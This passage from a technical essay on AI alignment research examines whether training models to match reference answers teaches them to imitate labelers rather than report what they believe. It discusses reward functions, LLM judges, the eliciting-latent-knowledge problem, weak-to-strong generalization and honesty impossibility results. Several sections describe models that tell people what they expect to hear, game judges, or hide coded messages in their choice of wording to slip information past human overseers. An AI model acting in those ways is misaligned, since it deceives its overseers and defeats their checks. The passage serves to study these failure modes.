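$$s_i = \max_j \log p(a_{ij} \mid x),$$

where *a*ᵢⱼ is wording *j* of option *i*. The gap on ARC-Easy shrank from 2.3 points to 0.1. On HellaSwag, a 4.4-point lead for the first model became a 1.3-point lead for the second. English and Spanish models trained on translations of the same text also moved closer together, and so did the English and Spanish scores of open models with 70 and 120 billion parameters.

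ParaEval paraphrases the wrong options as well as the correct one. Rewording only the correct option raised accuracy by about 8 points for the 1-billion-parameter model and 14 for larger ones (the paper's introduction gives a range of 5 to 8). Rewording only the wrong options lowered it by 12 or 13 points on the science questions. When both were reworded, the model trained on the original English fell from 44.5 to 41.5 percent on HellaSwag, which suggests that it had been ruling out some wrong answers because they were awkwardly written.

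ParaEval scores each answer by its most probable wording, not by the total probability of its content class. Suppose a model spreads 30 percent of its probability evenly over ten wordings of the right answer and puts 5 percent on a single wording of a wrong one. ParaEval compares 3 percent with 5 percent and picks the wrong answer. Janeiro and colleagues chose the maximum because they wanted to know whether a model recognizes the fact in any form. Using the maximum corrects for the test author's choice of words, but still favors a model that concentrates its probability on one phrasing.

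The same correction helps when models write their own answers. On Natural Questions, accepting paraphrases of the reference and improving the prompts cut the gap between the English and Spanish 1-billion-parameter models from 2.2 points to almost zero. On TriviaQA, another set of factual questions, these changes cut the gap only from 6.1 to 4.4 points. Using three language models as judges brought all the TriviaQA gaps below 2 points, so the lists of acceptable answers were probably still missing some correct ones.

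### When two answers count as the same

Whether two answers match can depend on what the question is for. *AutoVerifier* (Zhao, Shi and Shi, 2026) gives the example of 1 + 3.14 and 1 + π, which are different answers if a problem asks for an exact result but the same answer if an applied problem expects rounding. A bare "6.79" matches "6.79 Nm" if the question asks for a torque in newton meters. In genetics, "AaCCrr" doesn't match "AaCCRr", because the capital letter indicates a different gene variant. Many scoring programs convert everything to lowercase first, so they would treat the two genotypes as identical.

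AutoVerifier tries to learn these unstated assumptions from a judge's mistakes. Its developers ran a judge on 5,000 examples with known verdicts and had GPT-5.5 look for recurring errors and propose rules to correct them. A rule became code only if it caused no new errors on those examples. Some rules that required judgment went into the judge's instructions instead. In the finished system, the code decides the cases it covers, and GPT-5.4-Mini judges the rest.

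| Judge | Average accuracy on four tests of answer matching |
|---|---:|
| Exact match | 57.38% |
| Math-Verify, a program for comparing mathematical answers | 65.80% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini with the tests' own instructions | 91.03% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini with AutoVerifier's instructions | 91.29% |
| AutoVerifier, with instructions and code | 93.05% |

Most of the gain came from the code, which decided 32 percent of cases. Better instructions helped very little. When the researchers examined 80 of the remaining disagreements, they attributed 53 to ambiguity or faulty labels and 27 to the judge. A better judge therefore couldn't close the whole gap to 100 percent, because people hadn't settled what should count as the same answer.

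Dividing answers into content classes requires an equivalence relation, so the rule for matching answers must be symmetric (if A matches B, then B matches A) and transitive (if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C). Practical matching rules often violate both conditions.

Under the rule that allows extra information, the answer "Labrador" matches the reference "dog", but not the other way around. If one labeler tends to name the breed and another doesn't, the answer "dog" can be right or wrong depending on who wrote the reference.

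Matching numbers within a tolerance isn't transitive. With a tolerance of 1 percent, 100 matches 100.9 and 100.9 matches 101.8, but 100 doesn't match 101.8. A percentage tolerance also makes sense only for some quantities. Applied to years, it would accept 1980 as a match for 1998.

For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues counted two answers as the same if at least one implied the other and neither contradicted the other. Under this rule, "1998" matches both "1 October 1998" and "3 March 1998", which contradict each other. If a program compares each new answer only with the first member of a group, the order of the answers can change the result. When "1998" comes first, all three answers form one group and the entropy is zero. When "1 October 1998" comes first, they form two groups and the entropy is 0.92 bits.

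Researchers can still split the loss into content and wording if they define the class as every answer a judge accepts for one particular reference answer. But two reference answers to the same question may then have classes that overlap without being identical, so the labeler's preferred level of detail becomes part of the content.

### Rewarding any correct wording

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and the judge's verdict determines the reward. *General-Reasoner* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied this to about 230,000 questions from subjects such as physics, finance and history. The model reasons at length and ends with a short answer, which the judge, a second model with 1.5 billion parameters, compares with the reference. A match earns a reward of 1, and a response with no recognizable final answer earns −0.5.

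With a perfect judge and a reward of 1 or 0, the average reward on a question would be the probability of the reference's content class, *p*(*k* | *x*). Its gradient is

$$\nabla p(k \mid x) = p(k \mid x)\, \nabla \log p(k \mid x),$$

which points in the same direction as the gradient of a loss on content alone.

Ma and colleagues use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which rescales the rewards. For each question, it takes a group of answers, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose the model writes "At nine", "It closes at nine", "They shut at nine" and "The pharmacy closes at 8 p.m." The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, which become +0.58 for each correct answer and −1.73 for the wrong one. The correct answers get equal credit whether or not their wording resembles the reference.

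A judge that recognizes only a few wordings would bring back much of the incentive to copy the labeler's style. Ma and colleagues tested their own judge on 50,000 answers that Gemini 2.0 Flash, a much larger model, considered correct. Their judge accepted 78.7 percent of them, while a rule-based program accepted 22.2 percent. The program rejected "4.9 N·m" when the reference was "4.9 J", although the two units are equivalent for the work done in pushing a box. Because the test used only answers that Gemini considered correct, it doesn't show how many wrong answers the judge would accept.

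The better judge improved training only modestly. After 120 steps, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 60.1 percent on MMLU-Pro when trained with it, versus 58.1 percent when trained with the rule-based program. On three other measures, the gain was 0.4 to 1.5 points.

The reference's length also affects the reward. Ma and colleagues subtract 0.05 for each unit of difference in length between the answer and the reference, up to a maximum of 0.5. They wanted to discourage overlong answers, but the formula also penalizes short ones. In one of their examples, the reference is "30.0 torr, 26.3 torr" and a correct answer gives the same two pressures in a 17-word sentence. If length is counted in words, that answer loses half its reward.

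The rescaling can make a small penalty decisive. Suppose all four answers about the pharmacy are correct, and again count length in words:

| Answer | Reward after length penalty | Rescaled reward |
|---|---:|---:|
| "The pharmacy closes at 9 p.m." | 1.0 | +1.41 |
| "It closes at nine" | 0.9 | 0 |
| "They shut at nine" | 0.9 | 0 |
| "At nine" | 0.8 | −1.41 |

These answers differ only in length, so length determines the whole update. Training discourages "At nine" almost as strongly as it discouraged the wrong answer in the earlier group. This becomes more common as a model gets more answers right.

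### Rewarding the probability of the reference

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, removed the judge. Their method, VeriFree, has the model write its reasoning, *z*, and then inserts the reference, *y*, where the model's final answer would go. The reward is the probability that the model gives to this reference:

$$R = p(y \mid x, z).$$

If only one string is correct, this is exactly the average reward that a perfect judge would give after that reasoning. It is also less noisy, since training doesn't depend on which final answer the model happens to sample. If several strings are correct, the reward splits in the same way as the cross-entropy loss:

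$$R = p(k \mid x, z)\, p(y \mid k, x, z).$$

The probability that a model gives the reference answer is the probability that it answers correctly, multiplied by the probability that a correct answer uses the reference's wording. A judge that scores meaning would reward only the first of these.

Suppose one line of reasoning leads to a correct answer 90 percent of the time, but only 10 percent of those correct answers match the reference word for word. Its reward under VeriFree is 0.09. Another leads to a correct answer only 50 percent of the time, but it uses the labeler's vocabulary, so 60 percent of its correct answers match the reference. Its reward is 0.30. VeriFree gives the second a higher reward, although a judge would give the first 0.90 and the second 0.50 on average.

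Wording outweighs content whenever the ratio between the shares is larger than the ratio between the probabilities of being correct. In this example, that happens when the second line of reasoning has a share more than 1.8 times as large as the first's. If the two lines of reasoning were right 99 and 97 percent of the time, a share 1.03 times as large would be enough. The labeler's wording therefore matters more as the model improves.

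Wording also affects the reward more in long answers. Suppose the model is certain of the content and gives each reference token a probability of 80 percent after one line of reasoning and 85 percent after another. For a six-token answer, the reward is 1.4 times as large after the second line of reasoning. For a 50-token answer, it is about 21 times as large, though both rewards are tiny.

Zhou and colleagues limited this problem by using only questions with reference answers of fewer than seven tokens. To test the effect of equivalent answers, they also collected different correct forms of the answers to a set of math problems (8/5 and 1.6, for instance) and added them to the training data. This slightly improved the results, so relying on one reference seems to do little harm when answers are very short. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with VeriFree scored 67.2 percent on MMLU-Pro,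 compared with 65.9 percent for one trained with Ma and colleagues' judge.

The reward also influences the final answer, not just the reasoning. The gradient is

$$\nabla \mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}\big[R\,\big(\nabla \log p(z \mid x) + \nabla \log p(y \mid x, z)\big)\big],$$

where 𝔼 is the average over the model's reasoning. The first term makes reasoning more likely if it leads to the reference. The second is the gradient of SFT on the reference, weighted by *R*, and it raises the probability of the labeler's exact string.

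Training on the VeriFree reward can exaggerate a labeler's style when the reference answers vary in phrasing. Ana uses her favorite phrasing 85 percent of the time and each of three others 5 percent of the time. A model that copied this mix, as cross-entropy encourages, would earn an average VeriFree reward of 0.85² + 3 × 0.05², or 0.73, on questions where it was sure of the content. It could earn 0.85 by always using her favorite.

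Two earlier methods used a similar reward but gave the second term a constant weight of 1. Zhou and colleagues point out that those methods train a model to give the reference answer, "6", even after reasoning that ends with seven apples. They suspect that this teaches the model to give answers that don't follow from its reasoning. VeriFree reduces the problem because the reference has a low probability after such reasoning, which makes the update small too.

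### What a judge rewards besides content

Scoring an answer by a judge's verdict instead of the reference's probability removes the direct reward for matching the labeler's wording, but the judge can have biases of its own. Janeiro and colleagues cite studies in which language-model judges favored longer answers, certain styles, answers in particular positions and their own output. Chandak and colleagues cite another in which "null models", which give the same response to every question, won a high proportion of comparisons against real models. Those studies mostly concern judges that assess general quality. Such biases can have less effect on a judge that only has to compare an answer with a reference, but they can still have some.

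Showing the judge the reference answer is the fix with the largest measured effect. On the math problems, it raised DeepSeek-V3's agreement with the correct verdicts from 0.72 to 0.98. Chandak and colleagues also found no sign that judges with a reference favored their own answers, and replacing one judge with another didn't significantly change how models ranked. But they didn't test answers designed to fool the judge, such as vague ones or ones that list several possibilities. They suggest also reporting multiple-choice scores, to flag models that do well only with a language-model judge.

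Explicit checks for empty or contradictory answers help a little. AutoVerifier has a group of rules for invalid outputs and responses with conflicting answers. Removing this group lowered its average accuracy by 0.43 points, more than removing any of the other six. The rules had corrected 38 errors by the language model. However, the evaluation used existing answers, whereas a model in training can keep producing whatever the judge still accepts.

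The matching rule can encourage a model to guess. Suppose half of the labelers write "dog" and half write "Labrador" for the same kind of picture, and the model is only 60 percent sure of the breed. Under the rule that allows extra information, "dog" scores 0.5 on average. "Labrador" scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.8, because a judge given only "dog" as the reference will accept any breed. Naming a breed scores at least as well as "dog" however unsure the model is. Two-way entailment would remove this advantage where the reference is "dog", but it would also reject correct details.

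A judge's mistakes can favor certain wordings. Suppose it accepts 99 percent of correct answers in full sentences but only 95 percent of correct short phrases. A model that always gives the correct closing time can gain up to 0.04 in reward per answer by switching from short phrases to full sentences. Under VeriFree, a model that started with four equally likely wordings could gain up to 0.75 by learning to use the reference's. In this example, the judge reduces the pressure on wording by about 95 percent, and the remaining pressure favors full sentences rather than the reference's wording.

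GRPO can magnify the judge's remaining errors. If a model writes eight correct answers to a question and the judge wrongly rejects one, the rejected answer gets a rescaled reward of −2.65 and the others get +0.38 each. Random rejections mostly cancel out over many questions, but if the judge tends to reject a particular phrasing, the model will learn to avoid it.

This affects more of a model's writing when the judge reads more of it. Ma and colleagues' judge receives only the short answer at the end, so the style of the reasoning doesn't directly affect its verdict. A judge of advice or explanations has to read the whole text, so its preferences can influence far more of the writing. Ma and colleagues trained their judge on verdicts from Gemini 2.0 Flash, so a model that learns to satisfy it is partly learning which answers Gemini would accept. With a human judge, the model could have a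 similar incentive to learn what that person believes.

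## Whether scoring content alone reduces imitation of humans

A judge that accepted every correct wording would remove the reward for guessing the labeler's phrasing. But a model trained with it could still be either an *honest answerer*, which reports what it takes to be true, or a *labeler predictor*, which outputs its prediction of what the labeler would say. Both give answers with the same content on every question the labeler gets right.

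In 2021 Christiano illustrated the difference with a model that watches several days of video and then answers questions about the near future, such as whether Alice will take the train home tonight. Suppose the model has predicted that someone will blackmail Alice tomorrow. An honest answerer mentions the blackmail when asked about her. A labeler predictor gives the answer it expects from the people who write the training answers, so it leaves out the blackmail if the blackmailer has fooled them. In another example, an intruder enters a datacenter, takes over the drives that hold the surveillance logs and erases every trace of the visit. Anyone who checked the logs would say that no one had entered, and a labeler predictor would give the same answer even if it had detected the intruder.

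*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) turned this into the research problem of how to train a model to report what it knows when people can't check the answer, usually shortened to ELK. In the paper's main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault that people watch through a camera. If a thief tampers with the camera, the honest answerer reports what the viewers should believe given everything the AI knows, while the labeler predictor reports what they would believe after watching the footage.

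### Two reasons to expect a labeler predictor

Christiano gave two reasons why training might produce the predictor. The first is that the predictor may be simpler, which he illustrated with numbers chosen only to show how the argument works. Both models need a detailed picture of the world, which takes a trillion bits to describe. If that picture already includes people, the predictor needs only another 1,000 bits to find the labeler in it and read off what the labeler would write. The honest answerer has to translate its picture of the world into ordinary language, so it needs another 10,000 bits to describe what words mean. Under a *simplicity prior*, which halves a model's probability for every additional bit of description, the predictor starts with an advantage of 9,000 bits.

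He also proposed a way to cancel this advantage. The model would have two outputs, one honest and one predictive, that would have to agree on the training questions. Few of the people a model could imagine use language correctly, so requiring agreement narrows its picture of people and shortens the description of them by about 10,000 bits. Describing the two outputs takes 11,000 bits, so the net increase is 1,000 bits, the same as for the predictor alone. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, a follow-up written after work with Christiano, describes several ways this can fail. In one variant, the outputs have to agree only on questions that the imagined person should understand, and a model can satisfy that requirement by imagining a person who understands nothing.

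The second reason is that labelers make mistakes. Christiano and colleagues point out that the predictor reproduces a mistake and the honest answerer doesn't, so mistakes in the training data favor the predictor. This holds only when the model can foresee the mistake. In Christiano's example, a person counting the chairs in a room misses one that is hidden from view. If the model doesn't know about the chair either, the wrong label favors neither answerer. The predictor gains only if the model knows that the chair is there and that people tend to miss it.

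### Wording as a third reason

The commenter who raised the choice of wording in 2021 was in effect suggesting a third reason. It can be compared with the other two because cross-entropy, with base-2 logarithms, is also measured in bits. If the honest answerer starts with a lead of *B* bits, and the predictor's loss is lower by an average of *a* bits per answer, then after *n* answers

$$\log_2 \frac{\text{probability of the predictor}}{\text{probability of the honest answerer}} = na - B.$$

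The predictor becomes the more probable of the two once *n* exceeds *B*/*a*.

With Christiano's figures, the predictor starts ahead, and wording could only extend its lead. A harder test reverses the figures, so that the honest answerer starts 9,000 bits ahead. The labelers Ana and Ben favor different phrasings, so knowing which of them is writing saves 0.621 bits per answer. If the predictor alone could use that knowledge, it would cancel the honest answerer's lead after about 14,500 answers.

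Yes-or-no labels remove this saving but not the one from mistakes. Suppose 3 percent of the labels are wrong and the predictor can tell in advance which ones. The honest answerer knows the truth but not where the labeler will go wrong, so the best it can do is to give the true answer a probability of 97 percent. Its average loss is

$$-0.97 \log_2 0.97 - 0.03 \log_2 0.03 = 0.194 \text{ bits},$$

while the predictor's is zero. The lead then lasts for about 46,300 labels.

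| Source of the predictor's advantage | Bits per answer | Answers needed to cancel 9,000 bits |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wording and 3 percent predictable mistakes | 0.815 | 11,000 |
| Wording alone | 0.621 | 14,500 |
| 3 percent predictable mistakes alone | 0.194 | 46,300 |
| 0.3 percent predictable mistakes alone | 0.029 | 305,000 |

In this example, the honest answerer keeps its lead for about four times as many answers when the targets are content alone instead of free-form. Also removing nine tenths of the mistakes multiplies that number by a further 6.6. The Aya dataset, with about 204,000 examples, exceeds the first three thresholds but not the last. Unpredictable mistakes, such as random typos, don't affect the comparison because they penalize both models equally.

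Gradient descent makes small changes to a pretrained network rather than comparing complete descriptions of models, and nobody knows how many bits it would take to describe either kind of answerer in such a network. The calculation is useful mainly because it shows that a small advantage on every answer can outweigh a large fixed advantage, and that scoring content alone removes only one of the two recurring advantages.

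### The same style with different beliefs

The 14,500 figure depends on a questionable assumption, that the honest answerer can't learn who is writing. It could decide on the closing time from its own knowledge and then phrase the answer as Ana would. Let *s* be the number of bits needed to describe the labelers' habits. The honest answerer can either keep losing 0.621 bits per answer or pay *s* once, so wording costs it whichever is smaller. Wording alone can cancel its lead only if

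$$\min(0.621\,n,\; s) > 9{,}000.$$

For Ana and Ben, *s* is small. Identifying each one's favorite among four phrasings takes 2 bits, or 4 bits in total. Suppose everything else, such as how often they use it and how to tell from the question who is writing, takes another 200. The honest answerer recovers these 204 bits after about 330 answers, and from then on it keeps a lead of roughly 8,800 bits however large the dataset grows.

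A larger group of labelers could push *s* above 9,000. At 10 bits per person, the habits of Aya's 3,000 volunteers would take 30,000 bits. The predictor needs no extra bits for these habits only if its picture of the world already includes those people. That may be true of well-known writers and popular chatbots, whose text is common on the web. It's unlikely for anonymous annotators, whose habits both kinds of answerer would have to learn from the training data. If the model already contains information about how someone writes, an honest answerer could use it too.

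The disagreement is therefore about whether a network can easily use what it has learned about a person's style without also using what it has learned about that person's beliefs. The earlier evidence is mixed. The models that Gudibande and colleagues trained on ChatGPT's answers learned its tone and its use of lists but not its knowledge. But when Gao and colleagues put a website's address before a question, which website they chose affected the answers' accuracy as well as their style. Connecting style with beliefs is useful in pretraining, because a text's style is evidence of who wrote it, and so of what it is likely to claim.

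Wording might also help the predictor indirectly. Suppose a model has learned to recognize Ana because that helps it predict her phrasing. If she also makes predictable mistakes, the model can link them to its existing representation of her, which is easier than learning to recognize her just to predict the mistakes. Wording would then make the predictor easier to learn once mistakes appeared, even though wording alone wouldn't favor the predictor over an honest answerer with the same style.

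An experiment could decide between these views if it used labelers whose opinions vary independently of their style and include some known false beliefs. Researchers would train two copies of a model on questions that all the labelers answer correctly, one on the labelers' free-form answers and the other with a reward for content alone. They would then ask both copies about topics where the labelers are wrong and the original model was right. If the first copy repeated the labelers' mistakes more often than the second, the reward for wording would have pushed it further toward predicting the labelers. If it gave the right answers in the labelers' style, the objection would be correct.

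The model would also need information about what the labelers believe, such as biographies in its earlier training data. Otherwise, even a perfect predictor couldn't reproduce their mistakes. Another test would be to begin the model's answer with a labeler's typical opening and see whether that labeler's mistakes become more common. No one appears to have published such an experiment.

### Comparing answers instead of copying them

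Christiano replied to the commenter by proposing to stop training the model to imitate answers. Instead, the model would produce two answers, and a person would compare them. Training would change the model only if one was "unambiguously worse". If the answers were "At nine" and "The pharmacy closes at 9 p.m.", training would not change the model, because neither is clearly worse. "The pharmacy closes at 8 p.m." would be judged worse than either.

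This removes the reward for the labeler's phrasing as long as people abstain when answers differ only in form. It also makes mistakes less harmful, because a false belief does damage only when the model has produced the honest answer and the person is confident that it's the worse of the two, as a labeler who hadn't heard about the pharmacy's new hours might be. Christiano hoped to reduce such cases further by having the model explain how the person came to be wrong. The person would only have to recognize the explanation as plausible and refrain from a confident verdict, without having to discover the hidden chair. He added that the proposal still had many problems and that he didn't know whether they could be solved.

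In the comments on *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, Christiano suggested the same kind of feedback, together with a debate about which answer is better. A commenter replied that this only shifts the problem from answering honestly versus predicting human answers to "judging honestly vs predicting human judgments". A model can learn which of two answers a person will prefer, just as it can learn what the person would write. Christiano had made a similar point when he wrote that a model could try to game any loss function.

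### Questions that depend on a person

Answering well sometimes requires predicting people. Another commenter on Christiano's proposals gave the example "Is this good art?", whose answer depends on who responds. Even a factual question may require some knowledge of the person asking. For example, if someone asks whether anyone entered the datacenter because they are worried about a break-in, they probably don't want to hear about the authorized technician.

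A commenter on the follow-up divided answering into two steps, deciding which things are true and choosing which of them to say. A closed question, such as how many chairs are in a room, leaves little to choose in the second step. "How should I go about designing a chair?" has an enormous number of honest answers, and the best one depends on what the asker values. The commenter suspected that a model able to choose well among them would be doing something close to predicting a human. The follow-up's author was more optimistic, suggesting that developers could train on narrow questions with a single honest answer and, once they were confident that the model was honest, rely on it to generalize to open questions. The author conceded that it is difficult to become confident that the model is honest.

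This objection treats the customer and the labeler as the same person, but they may be different. Whether an answer about a pharmacy should mention the prescription counter depends on what the customer needs, and a model can predict those needs without adopting the labeler's belief about when the pharmacy closes. In a training set, however, the labeler decides both what to mention and what closing time to give. On open questions, a loss that scores only content therefore still requires the model to predict a good deal about the labeler, including which true things the labeler chooses to mention.

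### Messages hidden in the phrasing

Researchers have also considered removing form as a way to get honest answers. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on ELK, offered prizes for training methods that would produce honest answers, and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* describes a group of proposals in which developers would reward a model when its answers helped a second AI with some task, such as predicting future observations. The hope was that honest answers would be more useful than predictions of what a person would say, because they contain information that the person doesn't have.

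Free-form answers make this easy to get around. The model could tell people what they expect to hear and pass the useful information to the second AI through its choice of phrasing. For instance, "It closes at nine" could mean that someone had tampered with the camera, and "At nine" that nobody had. With four equally usable phrasings, each answer can carry two bits unrelated to its meaning.

Some proposals closed this channel by keeping only the meaning of an answer or by using questions with few possible answers. They also required the model's answers to be consistent with each other, to stop it from making up each one separately. The Alignment Research Center accepted that this fixes the simple case, but described a harder one in which the content itself carries the message. For example, if people can't check what is happening on the dark side of the moon, a model can invent details about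 it to use as a code. More realistic cases would use facts that are closer to the question but that the available observations don't settle. The center regarded this as a further pessimistic assumption, since such a code might be too hard to compute.

### Experiments with fixed answers

Researchers have tested how much models copy their labelers' mistakes when wording plays no part, mostly using labels such as true or false.

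In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns et al. used a small model as the labeler for a much larger one. OpenAI, where they did the work, posed the question as whether the large model would imitate its supervisor's errors or follow the supervisor's underlying intent. The usual measure is the *performance gap recovered*:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}{\text{accuracy with correct labels} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}.$$

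A student's performance gap recovered (PGR) is 1 if it matches the same model trained on correct labels. The research group EleutherAI points out that a student that imitates its supervisor perfectly, including the flaws, scores 0. If the supervisor is right 60 percent of the time and correct labels would bring the student to 90 percent, reaching 75 percent gives the student a PGR of 0.5.

The students did better than their supervisors. GPT-4, trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model with an added loss that encouraged confidence in its own answers, performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. Larger students also agreed less with the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to fit them. This suggests that a capable model doesn't automatically learn to predict the labeler. But *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* also reports that students generalized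 better when the errors were harder to imitate. In some cases, accuracy fell late in training as the student began to fit the supervisor's mistakes. A language model could find human errors easier to imitate than a small network's, because the language model has read so much human writing.

Mallen and colleagues took another approach in 2023 with what they called quirky language models. *MechELK* (2026), which uses these models as a test, describes them as fine-tuned to give incorrect answers while retaining knowledge of the correct ones. Because the researchers created this difference deliberately, the models can be used to test methods for recovering knowledge, but they are not evidence of how often ordinary training produces labeler predictors.

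Later work has found that the results of weak supervision depend heavily on conditions. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the data changes between training and use, the strong model often performs worse than its weak supervisors. A model that predicted its labeler perfectly would do exactly as well as its weak supervisor, so imitation can't fully explain this. *Trust Functions* (2026) cites theoretical work in which students inherit a teacher's systematic mistakes unless the structure of the data lets students correct them.

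The largest improvement came from AI agents doing the research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to train one with 4 billion to decide which of two chat responses was better. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days. Their best method also worked on math and coding problems, though another worked only on math. One of the top methods improved Claude Sonnet 4's score by only 0.5 points when the researchers tried it with Anthropic's production training system, which was within the noise.

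A PGR of 0.97 shows that a student can avoid almost all of its supervisor's mistakes. But the agents found the method by submitting predictions and receiving scores based on the correct labels, and no such scores exist for questions that people can't answer. The agents also found a shortcut in the coding data, where they grouped solutions by the language model that had written them and worked out which groups contained more correct ones. So even though the label was only "true" or "false", the writer's identity helped to predict it, much as it did for the annotators that Geva and colleagues studied.

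### Finding truth without human labels

If a model learns human mistakes from human labels, developers could try training it without those labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes fine-tuning a model on labels it generates itself, chosen so that each is predictable from the others. The paper reports that this can match or exceed human supervision. The researchers also used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet without human labels.

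In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether such methods find truth or just the feature that stands out most. They gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of solutions to grade-school math problems, one right and one wrong. They gave one randomly chosen solution in each pair an irrelevant feature. Depending on the experiment, a character in the prompt agreed with that solution, or the solution had extra punctuation or was in a different tense.

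Some of the methods used no labels. For another, the researchers followed Christiano's original strategy on a small scale. They trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, on easy labeled statements about which number is larger, then applied it to the math problems. The added features reduced performance, and more noticeable features reduced it more. On a set of political claims, most methods detected the speaker's political leaning even when the prompt asked about factual accuracy. Combining several methods helped only partly, and none was reliable on all the tests.

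Extra punctuation and a change of tense are purely matters of form. Form can still affect the verdict when the output is restricted to "true" or "false", because the model still reads free-form text. Canavan and colleagues used probes and prompts instead of fine-tuning on human answers, so their results don't show that SFT would have the same weakness.

### Naming the labeler

Developers can tell the model about the labeler's influence instead of hiding it. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) added a description of the evaluator to every training prompt. After training, they described a better evaluator than any the model had seen.

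In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. The simulated evaluator had a "suggestibility" *s*, drawn from between 0.5 and 1.5. It gave a reward of 1 for rejecting a wrong answer and *s* for accepting it, so the model gained by accepting wrong answers whenever *s* was above 1. When the prompts didn't describe the evaluator, the trained model accepted 47.9 percent of wrong answers. When the prompts stated the evaluator's suggestibility during training and gave it as zero in the test, the model accepted 21.6 percent. Descriptions that didn't match the actual evaluator did not help (47.6 percent). The result varied widely between runs, and three of the nine hardly improved.

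In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a Llama model on free-form targets consisting of political writing from four editorial viewpoints, two progressive and two conservative. After ordinary training, a Claude model judged 49.8 percent of its responses to new prompts to be even-handed. The figure rose to 64.8 percent when the training prompts had named the viewpoint and the test prompt asked for an unbiased one. Before fine-tuning, the model had scored 82.0 percent with the same request, so the method prevented only part of the damage from the biased data.

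These results give some support to the view that a model can learn a labeler's habits without adopting them. They don't show that the model became an honest answerer, because a labeler predictor would also give correct sums if told that the labeler accepts only correct sums. Harris and colleagues change which labeler the model tries to satisfy, and their method works only to the extent that the model can predict how a labeler better than the real ones would answer. Checking one-digit addition is an easy case because the model can work out what an ideal labeler would say.

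### What feedback cannot guarantee

In June 2026, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proved that feedback on a model's answers can't guarantee honesty. They represent the world as a set of variables connected by cause and effect. A question names one variable, *Y*, and the answer gives one value for it. An answer *y* is honest if no other value is more probable according to the model's own beliefs, given its observations *o*:

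$$P_{\text{model}}(Y = y \mid o) \ge P_{\text{model}}(Y = \hat{y} \mid o) \quad \text{for every value } \hat{y}.$$

An honest answer can therefore be false. A soccer referee who trusts a linesman's mistaken report is honest in calling a player offside.

An evaluator, who may be a person or a program, makes a best guess *E* about the right answer, and the model earns a reward of 1 for matching it and 0 otherwise. The evaluator makes a *learnable mistake* if, given the model's observations, the most likely right answer differs from the evaluator's most likely guess. Suppose a model has seen the pharmacy's new sign and also knows that the evaluator relies on an old leaflet. The model's best guess is that the pharmacy closes at nine, but it earns more by saying eight because that is the evaluator's most likely guess. More generally, the first theorem shows that if the evaluator makes learnable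 mistakes during training, every model that earns the maximum reward is dishonest. Random mistakes don't have this effect, because the most likely right answer is still the evaluator's most likely guess.

The second theorem covers evaluators who make no mistakes during training. Rewarding truth and rewarding agreement with the evaluator then favor exactly the same answers, so a model that tries to match the evaluator looks perfect. But it will give the wrong answer in any situation outside training where the evaluator would be wrong, while an honest model would not. A training method that doesn't distinguish between models that do equally well in training may produce either.

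The theorems make the simplifying assumptions that the people and the model divide the world into the same variables, and that every question refers unambiguously to one of those variables. The first theorem also requires that the model's answers affect only its reward. Friedl and colleagues note that if a model's concepts were very different from ours, it might be difficult even to define an honest answer.

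Every answer in this setting is a single value with no wording, so the result applies directly to training that scores content alone, even with a perfect equivalence judge. It would also hold for free-form targets. They would penalize an honest model that ignored the labeler's style, but an honest model that learned the style would still do as well in training as a model that predicts the labeler.

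The second theorem establishes only that training *may* produce a labeler predictor, not how often it will. It also requires indifference, so it doesn't apply if gradient descent strongly favors honest answerers, for example because they are simpler. The bit counts above are an attempt to describe such biases. Developers could also create a bias toward honest answerers by using more than the model's answers. Friedl and colleagues suggest feedback from interpretability methods, which examine a network's internal workings. The linear probes that Canavan and colleagues tested are a simple example of these methods, but they often picked out a more noticeable feature than truth.
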